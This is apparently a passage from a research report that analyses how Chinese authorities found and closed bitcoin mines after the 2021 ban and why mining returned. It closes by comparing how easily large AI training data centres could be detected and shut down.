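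Officials may have combined network and power data early on. A notice dated 4 July 2021, which Hashrate Index could not verify, described 59 suspicious network addresses in one Sichuan prefecture and told power operators to reinspect their stations while investigators pinpointed the addresses. If the notice is genuine, officials in Sichuan knew within three weeks of the shutdown that some miners were still running.

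Network monitoring works badly against miners who relay their traffic through another country, because their internet provider can no longer see them contact a pool. The authorities probably made this problem worse. CoinDesk's *China’s Qihoo 360 Built Crypto Mining Monitoring Software to Support Crackdown* (2021) reports that in November 2021 Chinese users could not reach some of the world's largest pools, because the domain name system was directing them to the wrong internet addresses. A block like this stops careless miners but gives the others a reason to use a foreign relay. F2Pool, a large pool, had the same effect when it stopped accepting connections from inside China.

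Many computers that contact pools belong to people who don't know they are mining. Criminals break into these machines and install mining software, which uses the victim's electricity to earn coins for the intruder. One alert can create a lot of work, and a guide that the Guangdong Society of Higher Education published in April 2022 warns universities to expect a long job. Network staff have to trace the address to a particular machine, which requires good logs, and then establish whether someone installed the software on purpose. If so, the guide advises them to keep the machine as evidence and report the case to the discipline inspectors. If not, they have to clean the machine or reinstall its system, work out how the intruder got in, and check other computers nearby.

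In November 2021, Renmin University of China told its staff to treat a processor running above 90% of capacity, along with many outgoing connections, as a sign of infection with mining malware. A long research calculation can also keep a processor busy, and anyone mining on purpose is unlikely to report these signs.

### The sweeps in Jiangsu and Zhejiang

In early October 2021, the telecoms regulator in Jiangsu province published the results of a network sweep. Forkast reported that the regulator had found 4,502 IP addresses involved in mining, 136.77 megabits per second of traffic to mining pools, and a little over 10 petahashes (0.01 exahashes) per second of computing power. *Science and Technology Daily* repeats the address and traffic figures from the regulator's website and adds that the miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions.

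The thousands of addresses together used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, a constant draw of only 10.8 megawatts. That was about 0.01% of the province's power demand, according to Bloomberg (2021). It comes to 2.4 kilowatts per address, less than one modern bitcoin rig uses. The traffic comes to 30 kilobits per second per address, less than an ordinary internet phone call needs, so nobody would notice it without checking where it went.

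The regulator's figures also suggest that most of this electricity wasn't used to mine bitcoin. Chinese rigs in 2021 typically used 58 joules per trillion attempts, so 10 petahashes per second would need about 0.6 megawatts. Unless the estimates were badly wrong, most of the other 10 megawatts must have gone into mining coins with different puzzles, probably mostly Ethereum. The sweep is therefore some of the best evidence that officials could find people mining on GPUs. It hardly mattered for bitcoin, because the computing power officials found was about one three-thousandth of what Cambridge attributed to China that September.

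Zhejiang, Jiangsu's southern neighbour, searched its network for mining and then visited some of the suspected sites. In July 2021 its internet authority identified 4,699 mining addresses and tied 183 of them to 78 state-owned bodies, according to Forkast, which cites a December article by the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission. In September four teams made surprise visits to 20 of these bodies and found that 14 were mining deliberately. The authorities eventually counted 34 bodies that had mined deliberately and 32 with infected machines, which leaves 12 of the 78 unexplained. They stopped 68 machines that were mining 12 currencies and punished 48 people, 21 of whom worked for state-owned bodies or the party.

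An earlier announcement by the province gave slightly different numbers, with 184 addresses at 77 bodies, according to CoinDesk's *China’s Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (2021). The gap is larger for the 20 bodies that the teams visited, which had 119 addresses in the October account and 36 in the December one. These differences don't change the scale of the result, as 68 machines at three kilowatts each would draw about 0.2 megawatts.

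The inspectors chose state-owned bodies even though these accounted for only 4% of Zhejiang's mining addresses. Officials cared about them because some paid subsidised prices for electricity, and because an employee who mined at work was taking public resources for private gain. The party could also punish its own members without going to court. In November, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reported that the NDRC would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned entities. These priorities did not cover people running a few rigs at home.

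### How much does the Qihoo 360 count show?

Qihoo 360, a Chinese antivirus company, published a much larger figure. Forkast reported that the company detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, mainly in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong. CNBC took the count as a sign that underground mining was still thriving, which was true, but the count is poor evidence for it.

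None of the four provinces had been a centre of bitcoin mining. They are populous and have many computers, and NDTV reported that Qihoo 360 found miners often used home broadband. Infected computers could explain much of this pattern. In December 2021, CNCERT (2021), the national network emergency centre, counted nearly 3.19 million Chinese addresses with machines controlled by malware, and Guangdong and Jiangsu had the most. If 2% of those machines were mining, they would account for more than half of Qihoo 360's total.

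The count is also a poor measure of computing power, because an address may belong to one infected laptop or to a shed with a thousand rigs. At Jiangsu's average of 2.4 kilowatts per address, 109,000 addresses would draw about 260 megawatts. The bitcoin mining that Cambridge had reported in China two months earlier would have needed around 1,800 megawatts. So either some of these addresses belonged to big mines or the count missed most of the industry.

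Qihoo 360 also had a commercial interest in a high count. It announced the figure together with a monitoring system for government agencies and companies, which reports each miner's address, location, network type and connection frequency, and recommends a response. More hidden miners made the system look more necessary. The count isn't necessarily false, but Jiangsu and Zhejiang had each found fewer than 5,000 addresses a few months before. If the four leading provinces had even half of the 109,000, they averaged over 13,000 each. Qihoo 360 was probably counting more kinds of activity than the regulators were, or counting them differently.

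### Inspections, tips and shipments

An inspector who sees the machines in person can usually tell whether they are mining. In autumn 2021, inspections intensified at colleges, research institutes and data centres in several provinces, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report carried by The Edge Singapore. The inspectors were looking for miners who had posed as data researchers or storage companies. The disguise was plausible because real data centres also use a lot of power all night.

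Governments tried to get data centre operators to do some of the searching. When the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization asked data centres for their no-mining pledges in June 2022, it also told them to search their premises immediately and stop any customers who were mining. This costs the city very little, but the operators earn money from the customers they are supposed to report.

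In September 2022, a notice in Gansu, a poor province in the north-west, required new data centres to monitor their power use, water use and how much of their capacity was in use, and banned them from mining. CoinEdition's *China’s Gansu Province Prohibits Crypto Mining For Data Centers* (2022) shows that the ban was a condition in a document about approving data centres. There is no sign that officials had found mines in any of them, though CoinGeek presented the notice as a fresh warning at a time of rampant illegal mining.

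Gansu had good reason to want the measurements. The province was part of a national programme to build data centres in the west for customers in the east, and the city of Qingyang alone planned more than 300,000 server racks by 2025, according to Forkast. Inspectors could not check that many by eye very often. If an operator reports that half its servers are idle while the building draws full power, an inspector at least knows where to start. The check depends on the operator reporting accurate figures, though the grid company can confirm the electricity use.

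Tips from the public can reveal things that electricity meters don't show. Mining rigs are loud, so neighbours may notice them, and a dismissed employee may know where they are. Inner Mongolia opened its reporting platform in May 2021, when it was also trying to limit growth in its energy consumption to 1.9% for the year, according to Tang, in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown sees Inner Mongolia call on public*. Tips are easy to collect, but officials still have to check each one in person, and a mine at a remote dam has few neighbours to report it. There seems to be no public count of the mines the platform uncovered.

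The authorities appear to have made the least use of sales and delivery records for mining machines. No documented search seems to have started from them, even though the trade was easy to see. Forkast reported that in 2022 Meta-Luban, a company that repairs and resells rigs, was openly handling about 20,000 machines a month in Sichuan and Shenzhen. Its chief executive said that most were going abroad. That rate comes to 240,000 rigs a year, and about 300,000 would have been enough to do all the mining that Cambridge found in China in September 2021. Beijing let people keep, repair and export rigs, so a delivery alone was not evidence of illegal mining. Officials could still have asked sellers which machines were staying in China, but that would not have helped them find rigs that miners had never moved.

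### Which mines escaped?

Off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites are major ways of hiding mines, according to Cambridge researchers quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Interviews with miners fit this. A small miner interviewed by Forkast took less than a month to move his rigs from large mining farms to scattered rural sites. A larger one, whom CNBC calls Ben, had about 1,000 machines on industrial power lines around the country and another 5,000 on hydropower in Sichuan. Both disguised their internet connections. Foreign mining pools helped Chinese customers do this, and could make a large mine look like a handful of machines.

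CNBC's sources thought that medium-sized miners had suffered most. Their power use was too conspicuous to hide, and they lacked the money and contacts to move abroad. Ben considered anything over one megawatt in one place to be sizable by then. Official estimates of the electricity saved show why inspectors would go after the big sites:

| Search in 2021 | What officials found | Average power | Average per find |
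|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, January to September | 45 mining projects | 750 MW | 17 MW |
| Yunnan, to the end of September | 246 hydropower stations supplying miners | 230 MW | 0.9 MW |
| Jiangsu, October | 4,502 internet addresses | 10.8 MW | 0.0024 MW |

The first two power figures are calculated from annual savings of 6.58 billion and 2 billion kilowatt-hours reported in *Science and Technology Daily*, which describes the Inner Mongolian saving as theoretical. They are rough, but the differences are so large that Jiangsu's investigators would have had to trace about 7,000 addresses to find as much mining as at one average Inner Mongolian site.

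The effort required therefore limited enforcement against the smallest miners. Officials had thousands of addresses and could have visited them all, but only at great expense and to save too little electricity to matter to any province. This can't fully explain why mining survived, because the surviving mines were large in total. *Science and Technology Daily* said in January 2022 that China had "basically" cleared its large mines by the end of 2021. That same month, Cambridge's map showed 40 EH/s in the country, which would have needed roughly 2 gigawatts. If every surviving mine used only one megawatt, there were about 2,000 of them, but some were probably much bigger. Marshall Long, a miner, told CNBC that his friends in the business in China usually ran sites of up to 20 megawatts on grid power.

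Off-grid dams can't account for all the hidden mining either. In December 2021 Kevin Zhang of Foundry predicted that China's share would drop to 5% as Sichuan's rivers ran low. Cambridge's figure for January was 21.1%. Some dams keep generating through the dry months, and miners who stopped using foreign relays could have raised the reported figure while real activity fell. Even so, a good part of the industry was probably on the grid in midwinter, where a state-owned company metered its electricity use.

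Officials could find the right place and still fail to stop the mining, as happened at a dam in Sichuan. Ben, a miner who had leased an entire off-grid power plant there, told CNBC that China Telecom reports its suspicions to the central government, which passes them down to the province or town, where officials phone the power plant. (Ben thought the company was watching electricity use, but network traffic seems more likely, since telecoms companies don't read power meters.) When officials phoned Ben's plant, the owner, who liked him, covered for him. Ben switched off his machines for a few days, disguised his traffic better and started again.

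Ben's two hydropower sites had a capacity of 20 megawatts, nearly twice the total found in the Jiangsu sweep. A visitor to either site could have seen thousands of machines. Instead of visiting, the officials asked a man who was earning rent from the mine. Some officials elsewhere protected miners.

Inspections in Xinjiang in December 2025 suggest that officials sometimes knew about much larger mines and let them run. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, cited industry sources who blamed a central government inspection drive for taking about 100 EH/s offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked this against pools' reported hash rates. Two pools that mainly serve North America had lost about 200 EH/s between them while cold weather was forcing American miners to cut their power use. Within days, the major pools' combined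 total was only about 20 EH/s below its earlier level. SpiderPool, which is of Chinese origin, was still down by about that much. Other Xinjiang miners may have switched off during the inspections and restarted afterwards, so 20 EH/s is a better guide to the lasting loss than to how many mines stopped.

Even 20 EH/s needs about 400 megawatts at the world average efficiency, more than half of what Inner Mongolia's 45 projects had used. Someone in Xinjiang's government or power industry had very likely noticed a load of that size. TheEnergyMag concluded that the authorities had tolerated remote mines whose operators kept quiet, and that the inspectors may have come because some operators had started boasting on Chinese social media.

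## Why did mining return despite the ban?

Mining returned to China mainly because local governments and power companies with surplus electricity benefited from it, and because Beijing enforced the ban only occasionally. Two rival explanations are that the authorities couldn't detect the mines and that China's leaders stopped caring about them. If mines survived because they went undetected, they should be small, scattered and well hidden. If they survived because local officials protected them, they should cluster where power is in surplus, and some should be too big to miss. If Beijing had lost interest, mining should have grown when the central government applied no pressure and shrunk when inspectors arrived.

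### Could Beijing see the mines?

Being hard to detect can explain how people with a few dozen rigs survived, but not how most of the computing power did. Luxor's estimate of 145 EH/s for autumn 2025 implies a load of nearly 3 gigawatts at the world average efficiency, so some of the sites must have been obvious to anyone nearby. A private miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that November that new mining projects were under construction there (GulfBase, 2025). A new mine needs land and a power line, so somebody in Xinjiang was evidently supplying both.

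The central government can be unaware of a mine that local officials know about, because it relies on cities and provinces to provide figures and arrange inspections. Court and party reports describe how one city's party secretary hid a very large mine for years.

### How Fuzhou hid a mine

Xiao Yi was Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province (not the better-known Fuzhou in Fujian), from 2015 to May 2021. According to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), Xiao and a businessman, Lin Qingxing, travelled to Germany after bitcoin's price surge of December 2017 and signed a deal with Genesis Mining, then one of the largest mining companies. Genesis would supply the machines, Lin's company would build and run the data centres, and the city would provide land, resources and political support. The city announced a "supercomputing" project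 with room for half a million servers and an investment of more than $1.6 billion, but did not say outright that the machines would mine cryptocurrency.

*Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023) summarises a state television programme about what Xiao did next. Xiao helped the company raise 2.4 billion yuan ($354 million) in government financing, including loans and guarantees, and presented it as a model of the local digital economy. When officials from elsewhere inspected the company, it was to "put up a performance" as a big data and cloud computing business. Xiao also asked city departments to falsify statistics and to record the company's electricity use under other categories. Whoever billed the company must have known how much power it used, but the false records hid what the power was for.

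The programme said that the company ran 160,000 machines between 2017 and 2020 and used a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity. Their power draw can be roughly estimated from a 2019 lawsuit in which Genesis sought the return of 560,000 graphics cards and 60,580 Antminer S9 bitcoin rigs. If the S9s were among the 160,000 machines, the other 99,000 or so held between five and six cards each on average, which is normal for a GPU mining rig, so the two accounts probably describe the same hardware. At about 1.4 kilowatts per S9 and 150 watts per card, the hardware would draw about 170 megawatts, ten times as much as the average mine that Inner Mongolia found in 2021.

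The arrangement came to light because Lin fell out with Genesis, a foreign customer. In September 2018 Lin's company accused Genesis of paying its electricity bills late, stopped paying out what the machines earned, and then redirected the coins to itself. People familiar with the case told The Block that the local government protected Lin at first, so Genesis went to the German embassy. The case eventually reached China's Supreme Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million graphics cards.

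In November 2021 the Communist Party expelled Xiao Yi, an official in Jiangxi province. This was the first time the party's anti-corruption commission had expelled an official over alleged corruption linked to mining, according to Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption*. On 22 August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery. He received six years for abuse of power, the charge that covered the mining, according to ChainCatcher's *Former Vice Chairman of the Jiangxi Provincial Political Consultative Conference, Xiao Yi*. The headline of Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) attributes the life term to both offences.

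The bribes went back to 2008, long before the mine, and came to more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million), including 57.8 million yuan that Xiao had not yet received. *Former Chinese political advisor sentenced to life imprisonment for graft*, a Ukrainian News article relaying Xinhua's report of the verdict, links them to construction contracts, business projects and promotions. The Block could not verify rumours that Lin had paid Xiao 8,000 bitcoins.

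Xiao may also have wanted the mine for ordinary career reasons. Silicon UK's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption* reports that in the television programme Xiao blamed a "distorted view of political achievements". A televised confession is weak evidence of motive, but this one fits what the city stood to gain. The project promised taxes, growth and jobs, and the company employed more than 1,000 people before it shut. Staff recalled that on some days seven or eight groups came to learn from its success. A city secretary who took no bribes would have had some of the same reasons to welcome it.

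Nearly all of this happened before the ban, so the case shows how an official could shelter a mine but isn't evidence that anyone did so afterwards. Later officials may also have learned to be more careful, since leaving a remote mine alone is much safer than subsidising and publicising one.

### Surplus electricity

Sichuan's government was slow to act in 2021, and the province had more to lose than most. In April 2020, the Sichuan city of Ya'an publicly encouraged blockchain companies to use its surplus hydropower, Cryptonewz (2020) reported. The city's guidance did not name bitcoin mining, but few other blockchain businesses could use that much power. When Liu He's committee called for a crackdown in May 2021, Inner Mongolia published draft penalties within four days. Sichuan took four weeks, and China Daily noted that Qinghai, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia had acted first.

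Inner Mongolia had missed an energy target and wanted its mines gone. Sichuan was reluctant to close its own because it was entering the months when its dams produce more electricity than the region can use. Even so, once the province issued its order, the mines lost power on time.

A province's interest in mining can also change with its electricity supply. Bloomberg reported that China was short of power in October 2021. Closing mines therefore left a province with more electricity for its factories and homes. The NDRC had by then warned Xinjiang, among other provinces, about its energy targets. Four years later, the miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that much of the region's energy could not be sent elsewhere, "so you consume it in the form of crypto mining". A former miner in Sichuan said that friends had recently returned to mining and that people with cheap electricity were still doing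 it.

Electricity that can't leave a region is worth very little unless someone nearby can use it. Suppose a power plant sells 100 megawatts of otherwise wasted output to a cryptocurrency mine at only $20 per megawatt-hour. Running all year, the mine would buy 876,000 megawatt-hours for about $17.5 million. Local officials who close the mine give up that income, and nobody in the area gets cheaper or more reliable power in return.

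Venezuela's national government faced the same temptation. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that the country's hash rate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s that spring. A mining researcher who covered Venezuela for Luxor attributes most of this to the state, which mines with power that the grid can't use while it forces private miners off the residential supply.

Idle data centres may also have helped mining return to China. A source at a rig maker told Reuters that cash-strapped local governments had invested too much in data centres, leaving a glut of both electricity and computing power. It is unclear how the surplus computing power would help, because ordinary servers are very bad at mining bitcoin. But an idle data centre could offer miners an empty hall with cooling, a large power connection and a legitimate-looking reason to draw a constant load. A data centre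 costs at least ten times as much per megawatt as a shed with fans, so nobody would build one for mining, but an owner who has already spent the money may accept any tenant. This part of the explanation rests on one anonymous source, and nobody has published a count of miners in idle data centres.

Bitcoin's price explains only part of mining's return. When the price reached a record of about $126,000 in October 2025, miners worldwide were earning 450 new coins a day, worth about $57 million. They had earned almost exactly the same dollar amount in April 2021, when the network was about one-sixth as large. At 20 joules per trillion attempts, mining earned about $115 per megawatt-hour at the 2025 record, compared with at least $165 in April 2021. Chinese miners had therefore shut down in 2021 even though they were earning more per megawatt-hour than they would at the 2025 record. The high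 price probably drew more people into mining in 2025, but cheap power and light enforcement had already let the industry in China grow to 110 EH/s by the end of 2024.

### Did Beijing stop caring?

Officials kept enforcing the ban through the following winter. Forkast reported that Dongguan, in Guangdong, seized 2,957 mining machines between October 2021 and mid-March 2022. Yunfu, a smaller city in the same province, seized 554 in one day. Shanxi announced a surcharge of 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour for cryptocurrency mines from 10 May. Reports of such measures are much scarcer for 2023 and 2024. Officials may have kept seizing machines without announcing it, but the growth in mining suggests they enforced the ban less.

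People in the industry began to interpret Beijing's attitude differently in 2025, although the written rules had not changed and the NDRC's industry catalogue for 2024 still provided grounds for closing mines. Hong Kong's law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, took effect in August 2025. That month, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering yuan-backed stablecoins. Canaan attributed its rising Chinese sales to a subtle shift in China's stance on digital assets, as well as to bitcoin's price and the disruption that tariffs had caused to its American business. Liu Honglin, the founder of a Chinese law firm, predicted that the government would gradually loosen its policy on mining because it could not completely stop a profitable business.

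None of this was permission to mine. Hong Kong has its own financial rules, and a government can want a digital currency it controls while objecting to bitcoin mines. Canaan also had a commercial interest, since it sells mining machines. But a miner deciding whether to buy rigs only needs to believe that inspectors are unlikely to come, and by 2025 many evidently did.

Beijing soon corrected the impression that it was relaxing its policy on cryptocurrencies. On 28 November 2025 the central bank brought together officials from 13 bodies, including the NDRC, the police ministry and the Supreme People's Court. The People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025) records their conclusion that speculation had revived and that the "prohibitive policy stance" would continue. They named flows of information and money as priorities. The statement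 does not mention mining or electricity, so it is evidence of renewed attention to cryptocurrencies in general but only indirect evidence of a drive against mines.

### How many machines stopped in December 2025?

On 13 December, two weeks after the meeting, Jack Jianping Kong, head of the chip company Nano Labs and former co-chair of Canaan, wrote on social media that mines in Xinjiang were shutting down one after another. Two days later, according to *Bitcoin Mining Network Rebounds After Scare in Xinjiang, China* (Burleson, 2025), Kong added that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day. An estimate of 400,000 idle machines circulated at the same time, and Harper put the lost load at about 1.3 gigawatts.

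These figures would fit only a fleet of nearly new machines. For 400,000 machines to produce 100 EH/s, each would have to make 250 trillion attempts a second, more than a typical new machine makes. For 100 EH/s to draw 1.3 gigawatts, the machines would have to use 13 joules per trillion attempts, which only recent, efficient models can match. Hidden mines across Xinjiang are unlikely to have had such modern equipment throughout. At 100 trillion attempts a second each, a more plausible rate for an ageing fleet, 400,000 machines would produce 40 EH/s.

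A one-day fall in the estimated hash rate is also poor evidence that miners switched off machines. An estimate from one day's blocks has a random error of about 8%, because the number of blocks found each day varies by chance, and the difference between two such estimates has an error of nearly 12%. The reported drop was about 8%, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large on roughly one day in four.

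Mining pools' figures show that machines stopped, but not that most of them were in Xinjiang. Many were evidently American machines switched off during cold weather. The hashrate of pools of Chinese origin fell too, but these pools have customers around the world, and Burleson notes that one of them, ViaBTC, has many in Russia. Low income was another cause. Mining revenue had recently hit a record low, and Luxor's chief operating officer told Bloomberg that miners were slowing their machines to save power, according to Asianet Newsable. Only about 20 EH/s of the loss lasted.

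The numbers were exaggerated, but there probably was a real crackdown. The hash rate of Litecoin, a smaller proof-of-work currency, fell sharply on the same Monday and had barely recovered by 18 December. Bitcoin's figures would not show closures of Litecoin mines. It is less clear whether the November meeting caused the crackdown. TheEnergyMag had already reported unconfirmed rumours of raids in Xinjiang in October, so inspectors may have been at work before the ministries met.

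### Notice No. 42

On 6 February 2026 the central bank, the NDRC and six other bodies issued Notice No. 42, which set new rules on cryptocurrencies. *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) notes that the State Council approved it. The notice replaced the central bank's 2021 notice on trading, but it left the NDRC's 2021 notice on mining in force and required provinces to follow it.

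One clause of the new notice covers mining. As translated in MEXC's *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026), it makes each provincial government "fully responsible" for dealing with mining in its territory. Provinces must search for and close existing mines and allow no new ones. The NDRC is to direct the work together with other departments. The order to close existing mines implies that many were still open more than four years after the NDRC first required their closure.

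The clause also bars manufacturers from selling mining machines or providing related services within China. *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the mining rules among the parts that continue existing policy and does not mention machine sales. But the sales ban looks like a significant change, because only ten weeks earlier Canaan had told Reuters that China permitted companies to develop, make and sell mining machines. The authorities had made little use of sales records before, partly because owning a rig did not prove illegal mining. Now a domestic sale by a manufacturer is itself a violation, which gives investigators a reason to ask who bought the machines. Manufacturers can still export, however, and the clause does not cover rigs already in China or private owners who resell them.

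Much of the clause repeats an instruction that had already failed to keep mines closed. Unlike Sichuan's order of June 2021, it sets no deadline and lists no sites. It does not penalize provinces that find no mines, and it relies for enforcement on local governments that profit from selling surplus power.

### Has the pressure worked?

Luxor's estimate of mining in China fell by a fifth between autumn 2025 and June 2026. Comparing this fall with the change in the world total helps separate the effect of enforcement from that of the slump in bitcoin's price, which hurt miners everywhere.

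| Period | China (EH/s) | World (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 to the turn of the year | 145 to 125 (down 14%) | 1,030 to 1,066 (up 3%) |
| Turn of the year to June 2026 | 125 to 115 (down 8%) | 1,066 to 940 (down 12%) |

China's share of mining fell only in the first period, which includes the Xinjiang closures. This suggests the inspections had an effect that lasted at least until the summer. However, Luxor's estimate may not be independent evidence, because the company explained the cut by repeating the figure of 400,000 closed rigs. The pool data support a lasting loss of about the same size, but they can't rule out that some miners had moved to another pool.

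Notice No. 42 came out during the second period, when Chinese mining shrank less than mining in the rest of the world. Between March and June 2026, Chinese mining fell by about 4%, compared with 8% in the United States and 5% in Russia. Philpot writes that enforcement in Xinjiang "continues to bleed underground capacity", but in the same article attributes the worldwide decline mainly to poor income. Poor income is enough to explain the decline in China too. Much of Chinese mining runs on very cheap power, so it might have shrunk even less without the notice, but the figures don't show that the notice closed any mines.

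Prices could make the notice's effect hard to measure for some time. Miners around the world are switching off for lack of income, so a fall in China's total hash rate would be weak evidence of enforcement there. In November 2026 the network's hash rate was lower than a year earlier for the first time in five years, and Glassnode compared the trend to the 2021 exodus from China, according to RBC Crypto's *В Glassnode сравнили тренд в майнинге с исходом из Китая*.

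### Short drives and slow returns

Chinese mining has closed fastest when the central government demanded quick results, and has grown back when it did not.

| Period | What Beijing did | What happened to mining |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | Asked local governments to ease miners out, with no deadline | China kept about three-quarters of the world total |
| May to July 2021 | Called for a crackdown, which provinces turned into closure orders | At least four-fifths of Chinese mining stopped |
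| Mid-2022 to autumn 2025 | Kept the ban, with few known drives to enforce it | Estimates reached 145 EH/s, up from 40 in January 2022 |
| December 2025 | Reportedly sent inspectors to Xinjiang | About 20 EH/s appears to have stayed off |
| February to June 2026 | Issued Notice No. 42 | Mining fell by less than the world total |

Mining's return fits the pattern of campaign-style enforcement, in which officials carry out short, intense drives on orders from the top and do little steady inspection in between. Cryptocurrency prices may explain some of the later growth, but they can't explain the 2021 shutdown, because mining was very profitable at the time. The ban probably kept deterring people even in years with little enforcement, since China's share of world mining fell from 21% to 14% while its computing power grew.

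Beijing probably chose not to enforce the ban closely between drives. Two or three gigawatts is a tiny part of China's electricity use, and finding the last mines would take inspectors away from other work. In 2021 mining was much more conspicuous, power was about to run short, and provinces were missing their energy targets. By 2025 the mines were using electricity that some regions could not sell to anyone else. To close them for good, the central government would have had to keep inspecting places where almost everyone involved preferred to leave them running.

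## Is AI computing easier to find and shut down than mining?

The largest AI data centres are easier to find than almost any mine that China closed in 2021, because there are few of them and their cooling equipment is visible from space. Small AI sites are about as hard to find as small mines. AI also raises a difficulty that bitcoin doesn't, because an inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of AI chips whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or forecasting the weather.

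### Why training needs big sites

Bitcoin rigs don't need to communicate with each other, because each one tries its own numbers and a failed attempt on one doesn't help the others. An owner can therefore spread 10,000 rigs over a hundred sheds without slowing them down. The mining addresses that officials found in Jiangsu in 2021 averaged only 30 kilobits of traffic a second.

Training a large AI model is a single calculation that thousands of chips carry out together. The model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that, several times a second, the chips analyse a batch of data, adjust the weights slightly to fit it better, and share the adjustments with each other. A large model is also too big for one chip's memory, so the chips pass partial results to each other while they process each batch. Avraham,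 Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of these links at hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. A single slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days.

Home broadband is hopelessly slow for the ordinary method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research group that tracks AI computing, takes the example of a model with 671 billion weights and connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each update has to travel both ways, at 32 bits per weight:

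2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training such a model takes some 235,000 updates, so the whole job would last about 5,000 years.

The fast links between AI chips in a data centre need a lot of equipment. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 AI chips with 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, and four of its sixteen racks serve only to connect the others, according to Tom's Hardware. The system draws 559 kilowatts at peak. About 190 bitcoin rigs would draw as much power, but they could share one ordinary internet connection.

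### The two compared

| Feature | Bitcoin mine | Large AI training site |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few rigs to hundreds of megawatts | Tens of megawatts to about a gigawatt |
| Time to build | Days or weeks once there is power | Around two years per building at Huawei's Horinger site |
| Power use | Steady, but easy to interrupt | Steady during training; interruptions leave costly chips idle |
| Cooling | Mostly fans | Cooling towers or large chillers |
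| Cost, including chips | About $2 million per megawatt | About $38 million per megawatt at Horinger |
| Chips | ASICs, nearly all from three companies founded in China | GPUs and other AI chips, mostly made by TSMC in Taiwan; Huawei's in many Chinese sites |
| Links between machines | None needed | Very fast dedicated network |
| Staff | Few | More, including specialists who know what the chips are doing |
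| Owners | Many, from individuals to listed companies | Mostly a few large companies |
| Outside traffic | Small, regular messages to a mining pool | Little that training itself requires |

The difference in cost explains several of the others. Epoch AI cites a mining company's figure of $30 million for each EH/s of new capacity. With rigs that use 15 joules per trillion attempts, one EH/s takes 15 megawatts, so the cost is $2 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the cost of that AI site, in Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or about $38 million per megawatt. Hardware that valuable is not kept in a shed cooled by fans. George and colleagues point out that miners who worry about regulation often put their rigs in containers so that they can leave quickly, while AI companies invest in advanced cooling and fibre-optic connections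 that they can't take with them.

Concentrated ownership also helps regulators. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large training sites as an attractive place to apply rules because they are easy to detect and belong to few companies. Inspectors could also track new chips fairly easily from the factory onwards, because TSMC makes almost all the world's most advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

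Network monitoring would be less useful against AI training sites than it was against miners, because the chips mostly exchange data inside the building and don't connect to a mining pool.

### How big are the targets?

No single AI site draws nearly as much power as the mining that China's ban stopped, even if that mining drew only the 4.5 gigawatts that Cambridge's later figures suggest, rather than George and colleagues' 6.4. The table compares the 6.4-gigawatt figure with estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and Epoch's pages on two Chinese sites.

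| Site or group of sites | Power |
|---|---|
| Chinese mining that the ban stopped | 6,400 MW |
| New Carlisle, United States (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, United States (SpaceX) | 946 MW |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (VNET) | 221 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW |
| Average mining project found in Inner Mongolia in 2021 | 17 MW |

By Epoch's estimates, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, and New Carlisle had passed it by November. The gap between them is well within the margin of error, since Epoch expects about a fifth of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Its figures leave out cooling. With a typical allowance for cooling, Colossus 2 would draw around 1.3 gigawatts at its peak, and China's ban removed about five times that much load. If every Chinese mine had been the size of the average one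 in Inner Mongolia, officials would have had to close nearly 400 mines to remove that load.

China's AI sites are much smaller than America's, and their chips do less computing per megawatt. Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only about 7% of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Horinger still draws ten times as much power as the average mine that Inner Mongolia found, and about as much as the graphics-card mine in Fuzhou probably did. The machines in Fuzhou presumably had no fast links between them, so the mine would have had to be rebuilt to train a large model the usual way.

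Sites of this size are hard to build secretly. Epoch used satellite images to follow Horinger from land clearing in October 2023 to the opening of its first building in June 2025. It could also tell which buildings were running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning cooling-tower fan leaves a coloured smear. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside were further clues. Part of the campus lacked the heavy cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch concluded that it probably had another purpose.

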